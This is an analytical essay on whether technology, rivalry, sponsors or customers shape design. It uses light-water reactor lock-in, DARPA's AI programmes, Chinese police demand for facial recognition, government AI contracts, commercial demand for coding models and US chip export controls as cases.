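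### Why are American and Chinese models so alike?

The leading models of both countries are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. Developers in both countries first train them to predict text, then refine them with human feedback and problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The clearest differences are that Chinese companies give away their models' weights more often and that their models have to respect the Party's political limits. This fits Clancy's picture of a common trunk with different branches. However, developers in both countries learned of the transformer from the same paper, so, like Hancock's rubber, it isn't an example of independent invention.

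Reasoning models are slightly better evidence for this view. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, and o1 had already shown that the approach worked, which was useful to know even without the training method.

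Other evidence could separate convergence that the technology caused from convergence through imitation or shared suppliers.

| Evidence | Points to the technology | Points to copying or shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal records | Both developers were using the method before either revealed it | One began after the other's release, paper or leak |
| Features that do not affect performance | They differ between models | They match, down to the mistakes |
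| Rival designs | Developers gave them similar money and compute, and they did worse | Nobody tried them at full scale |
| Hardware | Developers with very different chips choose the same design | The design changes when the chips do |
| Reduced contact | Models stay alike for years | Models drift apart, as research topics did after 1914 |

The row on useless features is probably the most practical, because outsiders can examine released models without permission. Two engineers who solve the same problem separately will agree on what matters but differ in their habits, whereas someone who copies will also copy the habits. Internal records would be more convincing, and the confidential protein deposits show how well such records can work, but AI companies have no equivalent database.

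The hardest test to run is whether developers using different hardware would still choose the same design. Transformers suit chips that do many calculations at once, such as Nvidia's, so developers may have settled on the same design because they bought the same chips. Google trains its models on its own chips, but it designed them for much the same arithmetic. Chipmakers now also tailor their products to transformers, so any other design looks worse than it might on hardware built for it.

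## Does the first large sponsor fix the design? The case of nuclear reactors

Nuclear power also settled mostly on one design, the light-water reactor. In the late 1980s, it accounted for 48 of the 56 power reactors planned worldwide. The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this design won mainly because the US Navy had developed it early, for submarines. If he is right, the Navy's need for quiet ships determined how most of the world generates nuclear electricity.

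### Three ways to build a reactor

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. These neutrons are very fast, but slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. The choice of moderator largely determines which fuel the reactor needs. A coolant carries off the heat from the splitting atoms, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

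In a light-water reactor, ordinary water is both moderator and coolant. Water absorbs some of the neutrons, so natural uranium cannot keep the reaction going and the operator has to buy enriched fuel. The two main versions differ in how they make steam. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid, and heat from that water makes steam in a separate circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

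A heavy-water reactor uses water whose hydrogen is deuterium, a heavier form that absorbs very few neutrons. The reactor can therefore run on natural uranium. But only about one part in 5,000 of natural water is heavy water, which makes it expensive to separate.

In a gas-graphite reactor, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons and a gas, usually carbon dioxide, carries off the heat. Early versions ran on natural uranium. They had to be large because neutrons travel about five times as far in graphite as in water (Touran, 2020, *Nuclear Reactor Development History*).

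By Cowan's account, engineers judged about 100 types of reactor practical in 1955 but only about 12 in 1958. Sales cannot explain that narrowing, because it came five years before an American electricity company ordered a full-scale commercial reactor with private money. Most of the 100 probably failed on paper or in the laboratory, as the technological view would predict. Cowan's argument concerns the later narrowing from about 12 types to one.

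### How an early lead can beat a better design

A technology has increasing returns when each use of it makes the next one more attractive. Builders learn from their mistakes, suppliers invest in making the right parts, and regulators learn what to check. *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants* (Mooz, 1978) analysed 39 American plants. Cowan takes from it the estimate that costs fell by about 10% each time a firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm's 32nd plant would cost 59% as much as its first.

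Some of this learning would have helped with any reactor. The firms that gained the experience were architect-engineers, which prepared the site and designed everything around the reactor. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, treats them as separate from the companies that supplied the reactors, chiefly General Electric and Westinghouse. The 10% therefore probably overstates the advantage specific to light-water reactors.

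Learning can lock in the wrong design. Suppose the first plant of design X costs 100, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%. The first plant of design Y costs 95, and each doubling cuts its cost by 15%.

| Plant number | Cost with design X | Cost with design Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 69 |
| 9 | 72 | 57 |
| 16 | 66 | 50 |
| 32 | 59 | 42 |

Without a sponsor, buyers choose Y from the beginning. But suppose a navy wants X for its ships and pays for the first eight. The next buyer can have the ninth X for 72 or the first Y for 95, so it chooses X. That purchase makes X cheaper still, which gives the buyer after that even more reason to choose it. Nobody ever orders a Y, although the 32nd Y would have cost 42, compared with 59 for the 32nd X.

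This lock-in would be fairly cheap to break. If buyers switched to Y after the eighth X, the first three would pay 95, 81 and 73, about 38 more in total than for X. The fourth plant would cost about the same either way, and Y would be cheaper from the fifth on. A company planning twenty plants would pay the 38, but one that wanted a single plant would not pay extra, because the savings would go to other buyers. About half of the American utilities (electricity companies) that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, according to Gillespie and colleagues.

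The example also assumes that everyone knows how good Y could become. Cowan drops this assumption by using a problem from probability theory, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. Each pull may win money, but it gives the gambler information only about that arm. Suppose one arm has paid out on six of ten pulls, and another has failed on both of its two pulls. The second arm could still be better, since an arm that pays out 70% of the time has a 9% chance of failing twice in a row. But a gambler who cares about winning soon will probably stay with the first arm and never find out. In the same way, early luck or an early subsidy can settle a choice between technologies even when everyone behaves rationally.

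### From submarines to power stations

Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Engineers at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, suggested one that used pressurised water. According to Touran, they liked this design because it allowed a very compact core and because the navy was already used to water systems. Rickover at first preferred liquid sodium, which promised high efficiency and silent pumps, and he had reactors of both kinds built. The *Nautilus* went to sea with a pressurised-water reactor in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* developed leaks, and the navy eventually gave it a pressurised-water reactor too.

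Rickover did try an alternative, though Cowan notes that he made his choice before some of his other studies were complete. Water was physically better suited to a submarine, where space is short. A power station has plenty of room, and its owner mainly wants cheap electricity. The view that technology sets its own course therefore explains the navy's decision much better than it explains what utilities did later.

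The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 added urgency. General Electric had been developing a sodium-cooled reactor meant to be the first economic source of civilian nuclear power. In April 1950 the project switched to building a submarine reactor, partly because the work was harder than expected and partly because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening. In 1953 President Eisenhower cut the funds for an aircraft carrier's reactor, and the government turned that project into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, had wanted to do more research first but was overruled.

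Allen writes in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (1976) that the United States chose the pressurised-water reactor in 1953 for the prospect of reliable power soon rather than cheap power in the long run. Shippingport, the plant built to this design, cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. But American officials wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain, which was about to open a large nuclear power station.

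This is good evidence for the rivalry view, and it goes beyond the prisoner's dilemma, which covers only the choice of speed. Haste favoured whichever design was closest to working, so the decision about speed was also a decision about design. However, the contest was for prestige as much as for strength, since using graphite in its power stations would not have made a country lose a war.

Naval orders then gave a few companies experience that nobody else had. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric had also finished or begun eight light-water power stations in America and Europe. A third supplier, Combustion Engineering, also began working on light-water reactors through the navy.

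### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price and to bear any unexpected costs itself. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the figure the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 of these "turnkey" plants, on which both companies lost a lot of money.

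The companies stopped offering fixed prices in mid-1966, but the offers had already created demand. Utilities ordered another 44 plants in the next year and a half, this time agreeing to pay whatever the plants cost. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) points out that this moved the risk to the owners and their customers.

Hardly any of these buyers had evidence to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whose history Cowan draws on, think that light water won largely because of such cost forecasts. The forecasts were badly wrong. According to Gillespie and colleagues, American plants completed after 1985 cost, on average, more than three times as much as earlier ones. Bigger and more complex designs, new safety rules and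 inexperienced owners may all have contributed, and perhaps costs would have risen even faster without any learning. Buyers chose light water because they expected experience to make it cheap, with little sign that it already had, and this expectation hurt rival designs as much as real savings would have.

The turnkey contracts fit the view that firms decide better than any other step in this history. Two companies accepted heavy losses to create a market, and they succeeded. But they sold designs that the government had already paid them to develop. They had also told Congress that they would not sell reactors unless the law limited their liability for accidents, which it did from 1957. State regulators let utilities charge customers for their investments, which AIER describes as a form of insurance for buyers of an experimental technology. The companies had much more influence over how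 fast light water reactors spread than over the choice of that design.

### American fuel for Europe

After the war the United States refused to share its enrichment technology, so Britain and France chose from the few reactor designs that work without enriched uranium. Both settled on reactors cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, which also suited their weapons programmes. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* explains that operators could refuel these reactors while they were running, which helps in making plutonium for bombs. In 1956 Britain opened Calder Hall, which produced both plutonium and electricity. For some years gas-cooled reactors looked more likely than light-water reactors to dominate the world market.

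The American refusal therefore affected reactor design, but not to America's benefit. It gave two capable countries a reason to develop a competing reactor, and customers who had one did not need American fuel.

Washington changed its approach in 1958, a few years after Atoms for Peace, when it signed an agreement with Euratom, the nuclear energy organisation that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had just founded. France had hoped that Euratom would spread the gas-graphite design across Europe. Instead, the agreement offered Europeans enriched uranium at a subsidised price for American reactor designs. The US government subsidised only types that had been tested in the United States, which greatly helped General Electric, Westinghouse and their European subsidiaries.

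This step is the clearest support for the view that the strongest states decide. The United States made the alternative to the French design cheaper, much as the navy's money does in the example of X and Y. It could not have forbidden the French design. Europe also influenced the United States. Cowan argues that European interest in light water reassured American utilities, and that the rush of American orders then encouraged the Europeans.

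France held out against light water reactors until 1969. President de Gaulle had supported the gas-graphite reactor as a matter of national independence, while the state electricity company, EDF, had come to think light water was cheaper. De Gaulle resigned in April, and in November the government of his successor, Georges Pompidou, abandoned gas-graphite. France then built dozens of pressurised-water reactors, at first under licence from Westinghouse.

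EDF was already arguing for light-water reactors before de Gaulle left office, and American utilities had by then ordered dozens of them. France changed designs soon after he left, as one would expect if power mattered. His departure probably determined the timing of the change, but France chose light water because of the American lead.

Britain resisted for longer and with less success. In 1965 it chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor, which used enriched fuel. Three groups of companies built it to three different designs, so they learned little from one plant to the next, and some of the stations took around twenty years to finish. The government turned to a heavy-water design in the 1970s, dropped it, and in 1987 approved a pressurised-water plant at Sizewell. By then the gas-cooled reactors had started to work very well, and Cowan notes that they had been more reliable than other types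 since the mid-1980s.

### Why Canada could take another path

Canada never switched to light-water reactors. It had worked with Britain on heavy-water reactors during the war, so it already had a lead in that technology afterward. It also had plenty of natural uranium but no enrichment plant, and heavy-water reactors can run on unenriched uranium. Cheap American enriched uranium was therefore much less tempting to Canada than to Europe.

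Canada also had a customer that would buy many reactors. A state company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, designed the CANDU reactor, and Ontario's publicly owned utility eventually built 20 large ones. Unlike a utility that wants only one plant, a buyer on that scale can afford to pay extra for the first few because it will get the savings on the rest. Sweden, France and Britain also ran small heavy-water reactors in the 1960s, but none of them went on to build a fleet of them, so access to the technology was not enough without a sponsor that would keep buying.

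This counts against the view that physics left only one workable reactor. It also counts against a strong version of the view that great powers decide which designs get built, since Canada, a middling power that borders the United States and is on very good terms with it, used its own design for decades. But Canada had far less influence abroad than the United States. It sold CANDUs to a few countries, including South Korea and Romania, while most of the world bought light-water reactors.

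### Was light water really worse?

If light water was the best design, the navy's early choice made little difference except to the timing. Cowan calls light water inferior but concedes that nobody can prove this. He defines the "superior" technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had won. Identifying it would require knowing how heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have turned out after decades of the money and attention that light water got.

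The evidence he does have is mixed. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors produced a larger share of their maximum output than light-water ones. But his figures aren't adjusted for differences in regulation, and the gap is much smaller between countries than between individual reactors, because Belgium and Sweden ran their light-water plants extremely well. Output is also only one factor in cost, and heavy-water plants have to buy their heavy water.

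Experts in the 1950s did not think light water was a poor choice either. In a 1954 summary of American studies, Theodore Stern put the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor, 0.65 from a fast breeder (a reactor with no moderator, which produces more fuel than it uses), 0.68 from a pressurised-water reactor and 1.03 from a sodium-graphite one. He warned that even the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of error. The estimates were too uncertain for anyone to choose a design on cost alone. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical, which goes well beyond this evidence.

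Gillespie and colleagues offer the most serious rebuttal, arguing that other designs failed in America mainly because light water did better in the AEC's own trials. More than half of the experimental power reactors they list used other designs, so the alternatives were tested. The AEC then helped utilities to build demonstration plants of several types. A fast breeder near Detroit, completed in 1963, never entered commercial service because of safety and technical problems. The pressurised-water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, by contrast, reached full power in 1961 and cost 23% less than planned, according to Touran.

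These results explain why a sensible utility would have bought light water in 1963, but they do not show that it had the most potential. Before Rowe opened, the navy had already paid for years of work on pumps, valves, welding and materials for pressurised water, and Cowan's theory predicts that a design with such a head start would win the trials. Breakthrough Journal's *Five Pro-Nuclear But Myths* argues that there was little reason to take on the costs of an unfamiliar reactor in the 1960s and 1970s, when conventional plants were competitive. This is compatible with Cowan's theory, because a buyer who is offered the ninth X for 72 and the first Y for 95 has the same reason to choose X.

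The failure of the next challenger, the gas-cooled reactor, seems better explained by lock-in than by merit. In the early 1970s the American company General Atomic took orders for large gas-cooled reactors, but all the orders fell through within a few years. Three of the six utilities involved were also planning light-water plants. When slowing demand for electricity forced them to make cuts, they dropped the unfamiliar gas-cooled design and kept all their light-water plans.

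The Soviet Union is harder to explain with Cowan's argument. It did not depend on American fuel or buy American reactors, and in the 1950s it was working on at least half a dozen types. It built many graphite reactors, including the one that exploded at Chernobyl, but pressurised water became its main export and, later, Russia's standard design for large new plants. This may be because light water really is better, or because the Soviet navy also wanted nuclear submarines and put pressurised-water reactors in most of them. In either case, the world might have ended up with the same reactor if a different great power had been the first large sponsor.

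Several reactor designs were probably good enough to support a large industry, and the first large sponsor probably did much to decide which of them would. But it could not have made every design succeed. The US Navy, a very large sponsor, could not get its sodium reactor to work properly. American light-water reactors also needed the subsidised fuel of 1958 and the turnkey contracts of 1963 before most other countries adopted them.

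### Why nobody has broken the lock-in

Light water's lead has outlasted the conditions that created it. Nuclear Engineering International describes three ways a technology can lose such a lead: a crisis, a change in regulation, or a rival that develops in a niche market. Nuclear power has been through a crisis of accidents and enormous cost overruns, but governments and utilities mostly responded by building fewer reactors, not different ones. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* describes a later survey about new plants in which American utility executives rejected every radical departure from proven technology and asked for better light-water reactors.

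Regulation mostly favours light-water reactors, because the rules were developed around them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026) finds that the structure of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still suits large light-water plants best. The alliance is more hopeful about small factory-made reactors, some of which use other coolants. It cites modelling in which they become cheaper than large plants within the first dozen units, even though the first ones cost more. But manufacturers need enough orders to justify building the factories, and some customers must be willing to buy the expensive early units.

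## Do governments and customers change what AI research produces?

The US Navy paid for a submarine reactor, and most of the world's nuclear power stations now use a version of it. Sponsors of AI have rarely specified a design so closely. They usually ask for a capability, such as understanding speech or finding a face in a crowd, and let researchers decide how to provide it. Their money almost certainly produces more AI, but it can increase every kind of work at once. Evidence that it also produces different AI would have to come from changes in each kind's share of the total.

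### From open-ended grants to yearly demonstrations

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began funding AI on a large scale in 1963, when it gave MIT about $2 million for computing research. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, wanted machines that people could work with interactively. He generally picked good researchers and let them set their own goals. With ARPA's money, a team in California built Shakey, a robot that planned its own route through a few rooms. The armed forces got no useful robot from the project, but in 1968 the team published A*, a method for finding the shortest route. Programmers still use it in maps and video games.

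In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to stop funding research that had no direct military purpose, and ARPA's requests soon became more specific. In 1971 ARPA asked for programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and allowed five years. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, though it could handle only sentences that followed a narrow set of rules. A statistical method tried in another Carnegie Mellon system mattered more, and dominated speech recognition for decades. The timing of ARPA's change is consistent with politics steering research, but early AI had also disappointed many of its backers by then, which may have contributed.

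The next big increase in funding followed a challenge from Japan. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981, according to *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982). The Japanese government wanted innovative computers for the 1990s and backed machines that would reason by formal logic and carry out many steps at once. Two years later DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had already wanted a larger programme, and fear of Japan helped to persuade Congress to pay for it. Rivalry therefore affected the programme's size and timing more than its ideas.

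DARPA organised the work around three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a carrier group in battle. Each team had to demonstrate a more capable prototype every year. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the DARPA manager who helped outline these applications wanted them to interest the armed services and to suit the capabilities he expected Kahn's researchers to produce. DARPA's demands therefore already reflected what researchers thought was feasible.

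| Sponsor and period | What it asked for | What researchers built | What outlasted the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA, 1960s | Interactive computing, with few fixed targets | Shakey and shared computer systems | A* and strong AI laboratories at a few universities |
| ARPA, 1971–76 | Programs that understand connected speech | Harpy and several rivals | Statistical speech recognition |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Prototype machines and programming languages for them | Trained researchers, but few commercial products |
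| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | A vehicle, a pilot's assistant and battle management | Prototypes of all three, and parallel computers | Research on robot navigation and military planning |

DARPA's autonomous vehicle is the best evidence that a sponsor's request can alter a design. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with the next major advance in outdoor robot mobility. Earlier robots had struggled because computers took too long to work out depth from pairs of images and rangefinders were too slow. DARPA wanted its vehicle to drive in open country as well as on roads, and it carried a laser scanner. In the same period, a West German team under Ernst Dickmanns was developing a van to follow roads at speed. The van tracked a few features of the road, such as its edges, and in 1987 it reached about 96 km/h on an empty motorway,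 many times the speed of the American vehicle. The different requirements seem to have led to different designs, though the two teams also had different ideas about how a computer should see.

Strategic Computing also helped to pay for ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer in the late 1980s from examples of human driving. Much of the programme's AI consisted of hand-written rules, an approach that later researchers largely abandoned in favour of neural networks. DARPA had chosen to fund self-driving vehicles for other reasons, but that choice gave researchers a chance to show that neural networks could work when the method was unfashionable.

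### What police data did for Chinese AI firms

No one can know what Carnegie Mellon would have built if a carmaker had funded it. Economists have found a better comparison in China's facial recognition industry, where thousands of similar firms received different kinds of government contracts or none at all.

A facial recognition system learns from enormous numbers of images, and the Chinese police have more of them than anyone else. Firms that process video for a police force get access to it. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, close to the whole industry, and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software products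 each firm registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

A police contract also brings a firm money, reputation and political connections, so a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person to firms whose first police contract came from an area with fewer. If the contracts were otherwise alike, any difference in how the two groups' output changed afterwards should come from the data.

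Over three years, the firms with more data released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2%, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had shown similar trends before their contracts. The commercial result held when the economists controlled for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. The commercial estimate is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products.

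Police data therefore increased the number of products and seems to have raised the share made for government. But these products are categorized by customer, and products for different customers can contain the same technology. An algorithm that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper around a store, which is how Beraja and colleagues explain the commercial gains. The state may have influenced commercial AI mainly by making it cheaper to develop products that track people.

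The measurements are indirect. The economists could not observe the data each firm received, so they used the density of cameras as a proxy. They sorted the products by customer with a machine-learning program, and its labels typically matched human labels only 72% of the time. Counting products also gives a minor tool the same weight as an important one, although the results were similar when the economists counted only major releases.

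### When unrest creates the demand

Chinese police might buy facial recognition for many reasons, including traffic control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for purchases with a political motive by comparing 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of AI in the following quarter. They took the reports from a global database of news events.

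When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both, so the economists predicted unrest from the local weather combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest but should have little other influence on what software the police buy. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation.

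The purchases also appear to have reduced unrest. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect. The effect fell by about half where police had also bought more cameras. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run local governments had both more technology and less unrest.

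Firms that won a police contract after a quarter of high unrest produced about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. These included about 3.5 more government products and 5.1 more commercial ones. Before a contract, the average firm had produced 6.3 government products and 9.3 commercial ones, so both categories grew by about 55%. On these figures, demand from worried officials increased the firms' output but kept the ratio of government to commercial products roughly the same.

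That seems to conflict with the tilt in the earlier study, but the two papers make different comparisons. *AI-tocracy* measures the effect of a whole contract, including the money and reputation, which a firm can use for any customer, while *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* measures the effect of extra police data, which should help most with police work. Both sets of estimates are also imprecise, so chance could explain part of the difference. Beraja and colleagues did find an increase in government software with surveillance functions.

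They also found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, for example by losing engineers to the winners. Winning such a contract roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. However, they describe the new products as generally "micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions", meaning improvements within an existing technology, and they do not argue that Chinese AI owes most of its progress to repression.

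Both studies include only firms that already worked on facial recognition, which is probably a bigger limitation than any of the measurement problems. Police demand may have had its largest effect earlier, when engineers and investors were choosing between facial recognition and other fields, such as medical imaging. A sample of facial recognition firms cannot show what those people would have built without that demand.

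### Why so much computer vision is about people

Research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, was already concentrating on people in the United States as well as in China. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference in the field and more than 23,000 patents that drew on them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, most of the work concerned detecting humans, though computer vision can also help with driverless cars, protein design and climate models.

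The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100, 90% of papers and 86% of patents extracted data about people, Nature Asia reports. Some papers referred to people as "objects". The United States and China produced far more of the research behind surveillance patents than any other country. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the three leading institutions.

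An explanation that relies on Chinese police forces does not easily account for the American lead. Advertisers, phone makers, social networks and the US armed forces all had reasons to want software that recognises people, and researchers could get billions of free photographs of people from the internet. Chinese firms could then adapt methods that American laboratories had published.

The study traces where ideas went but doesn't establish who asked for them. A patent can cite a paper whose authors had no interest in surveillance and no money from anyone who did. The definition of surveillance is also broad enough to include a car that detects pedestrians to avoid them, since it extracts data about people. The conference also grew a great deal, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers need not mean that a larger share of them led to surveillance. The researchers could settle whether sponsorship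 mattered by comparing papers that had military or police funding with papers on similar subjects that did not.

### The wider record of wartime and defence research

Two larger studies measure how state funding affects research in general. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other wartime needs. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded and found that its money started clusters of high-technology industry across the country. These clusters had more new companies and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had supported.

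This is the strongest evidence that a sponsor can change the content of research, because the change lasted long after the sponsor had gone. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence to self-reinforcing growth as companies and skilled people gathered in the same places. A similar lock-in helped light-water reactors. But wartime officials probably favoured fields that were already promising, such as electronics, and the Cold War brought defence money to many of the same fields. Some of the shift might therefore have happened under any government.

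Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied how government-funded research affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries across the OECD countries and firms in France. In the 2019 version of the study, they found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money. For example, if a government funds $20 million of an industry's research and companies fund $80 million, an extra $2 million from the government would lead companies to spend an extra $4 million to $4.8 million. Governments may fund research in industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this, the economists used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects.

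The result is about how much research was done and does not show whether the research topics changed. It also weakens the idea that a state can keep the benefits for itself, because government funding in one country raised private research spending in the same industry abroad.

Neither result transfers easily to current AI, where the state provides little of the money. A 10% increase in the US government's non-defence AI research budget for 2025 would have been about $330 million. If private investment in American AI companies had risen by 5% in response, as research spending did in the industries that Moretti and colleagues studied, investors would have added about $14 billion, which is hard to believe. A sponsor that supplies about 1% of the money needs some other source of influence, such as the exclusive data that the Chinese police could offer.

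### What governments order from AI companies now

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would equal about 0.3% of private investment in American AI companies that year.

Government agencies have obtained adapted versions of commercial models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that it had developed with their feedback. These models refuse less often to work with classified material, and they handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages and dialects better. The changes affect how the models behave, but they come late in a process that Anthropic designed for other customers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, from January 2025, changed even less. Agencies could run it in their own cloud systems, but it used the models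 OpenAI already sold. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their existing products for a nominal $1, a price that gives agencies little leverage to ask for a new design.

Claude, which supported American operations in Iran in 2026, also began as a general-purpose commercial model. The Pentagon would presumably have needed years and many billions of dollars to develop its own equivalent.

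Military buyers have more influence over narrower systems that civilians do not need. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the drone software company Auterion to supply Ukraine with 33,000 small computers that let a drone keep following its target after jamming cuts off the pilot. The computers rely largely on ordinary computer vision, but without a war few customers would have paid to put it into a cheap drone and make it reliable under jamming. The same was true of Project Maven's software for analysing drone footage. In these cases the military decided the product's purpose, which determined much of its design.

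### How coding became a priority

Programmers and their employers have probably had more effect than any government on what the leading laboratories train models to do. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on public code in 2021, and the software company GitHub sold it as an assistant called Copilot. In 2025 several companies released models for programming, including OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and xAI's Grok Code Fast. All are language models, so this demand led to specialised versions of the dominant design rather than an alternative to it.

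Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and test software with little supervision, in February 2025. A year later the company said the tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, out of about $14 billion in total. Coding accounts for more of that revenue than the tool's sales alone, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their own programming tools.

AI companies with different customers release different products, which fits the idea that customers influence what companies develop. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of individual users, and in 2025 it released a popular image generator and an app for making short videos. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, released neither that year. Both companies had the skills and money to build either product.

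AI laboratories also had reasons other than revenue to work on coding. Code can be checked automatically, which makes programming easier to teach a model than most skills. The laboratories employ many programmers, and a model that writes good code speeds up their own research. They have also worked hard on competition mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically but there are hardly any paying customers. Models would therefore probably have become good at programming even if nobody had paid to use them.

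Customers' influence is easier to see in the kind of programming the models do. A laboratory that cared only about easy training could have stuck to short puzzles from programming contests, which are at least as easy to check as real software. But companies pay for models that can find their way around a large body of old code, change it without breaking anything else, and keep working for hours. Developers have had to build new training tasks and tools to teach those skills. Models can then use the same skills for other long jobs on a computer, so software companies' demands have also affected what the models can do for everyone else.

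## Can one country hold back another's AI?

A government can try to influence another country's AI by withholding what its developers need. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies might respond by building the same models later, or by building different models that suit the hardware they can get. If enough chips reach them anyway, the restrictions might not delay or change their models.

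### How the controls define an advanced chip

The American export rules score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

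In 2022 American export rules covered powerful chips only if they also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which did AI calculations as quickly as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and sold it in China without a licence. A year later the government dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of performance relative to a chip's size. It also required exporters to notify it about some chips just below the limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification rules began for a chip of its size. Neither the H800 nor the H20 would exist without American regulations, so export controls have changed the design of some chips, though both chips are cut-down versions of products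 Nvidia already made.

The controls can work because few companies can make chips above the threshold. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of them, and TSMC manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Most of these companies are not American, but the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. In late 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of that equipment, have their own controls, although The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both as unwilling participants. Controls on chips limit how much AI China can develop now, while controls on equipment and memory affect whether it can later make the chips itself.

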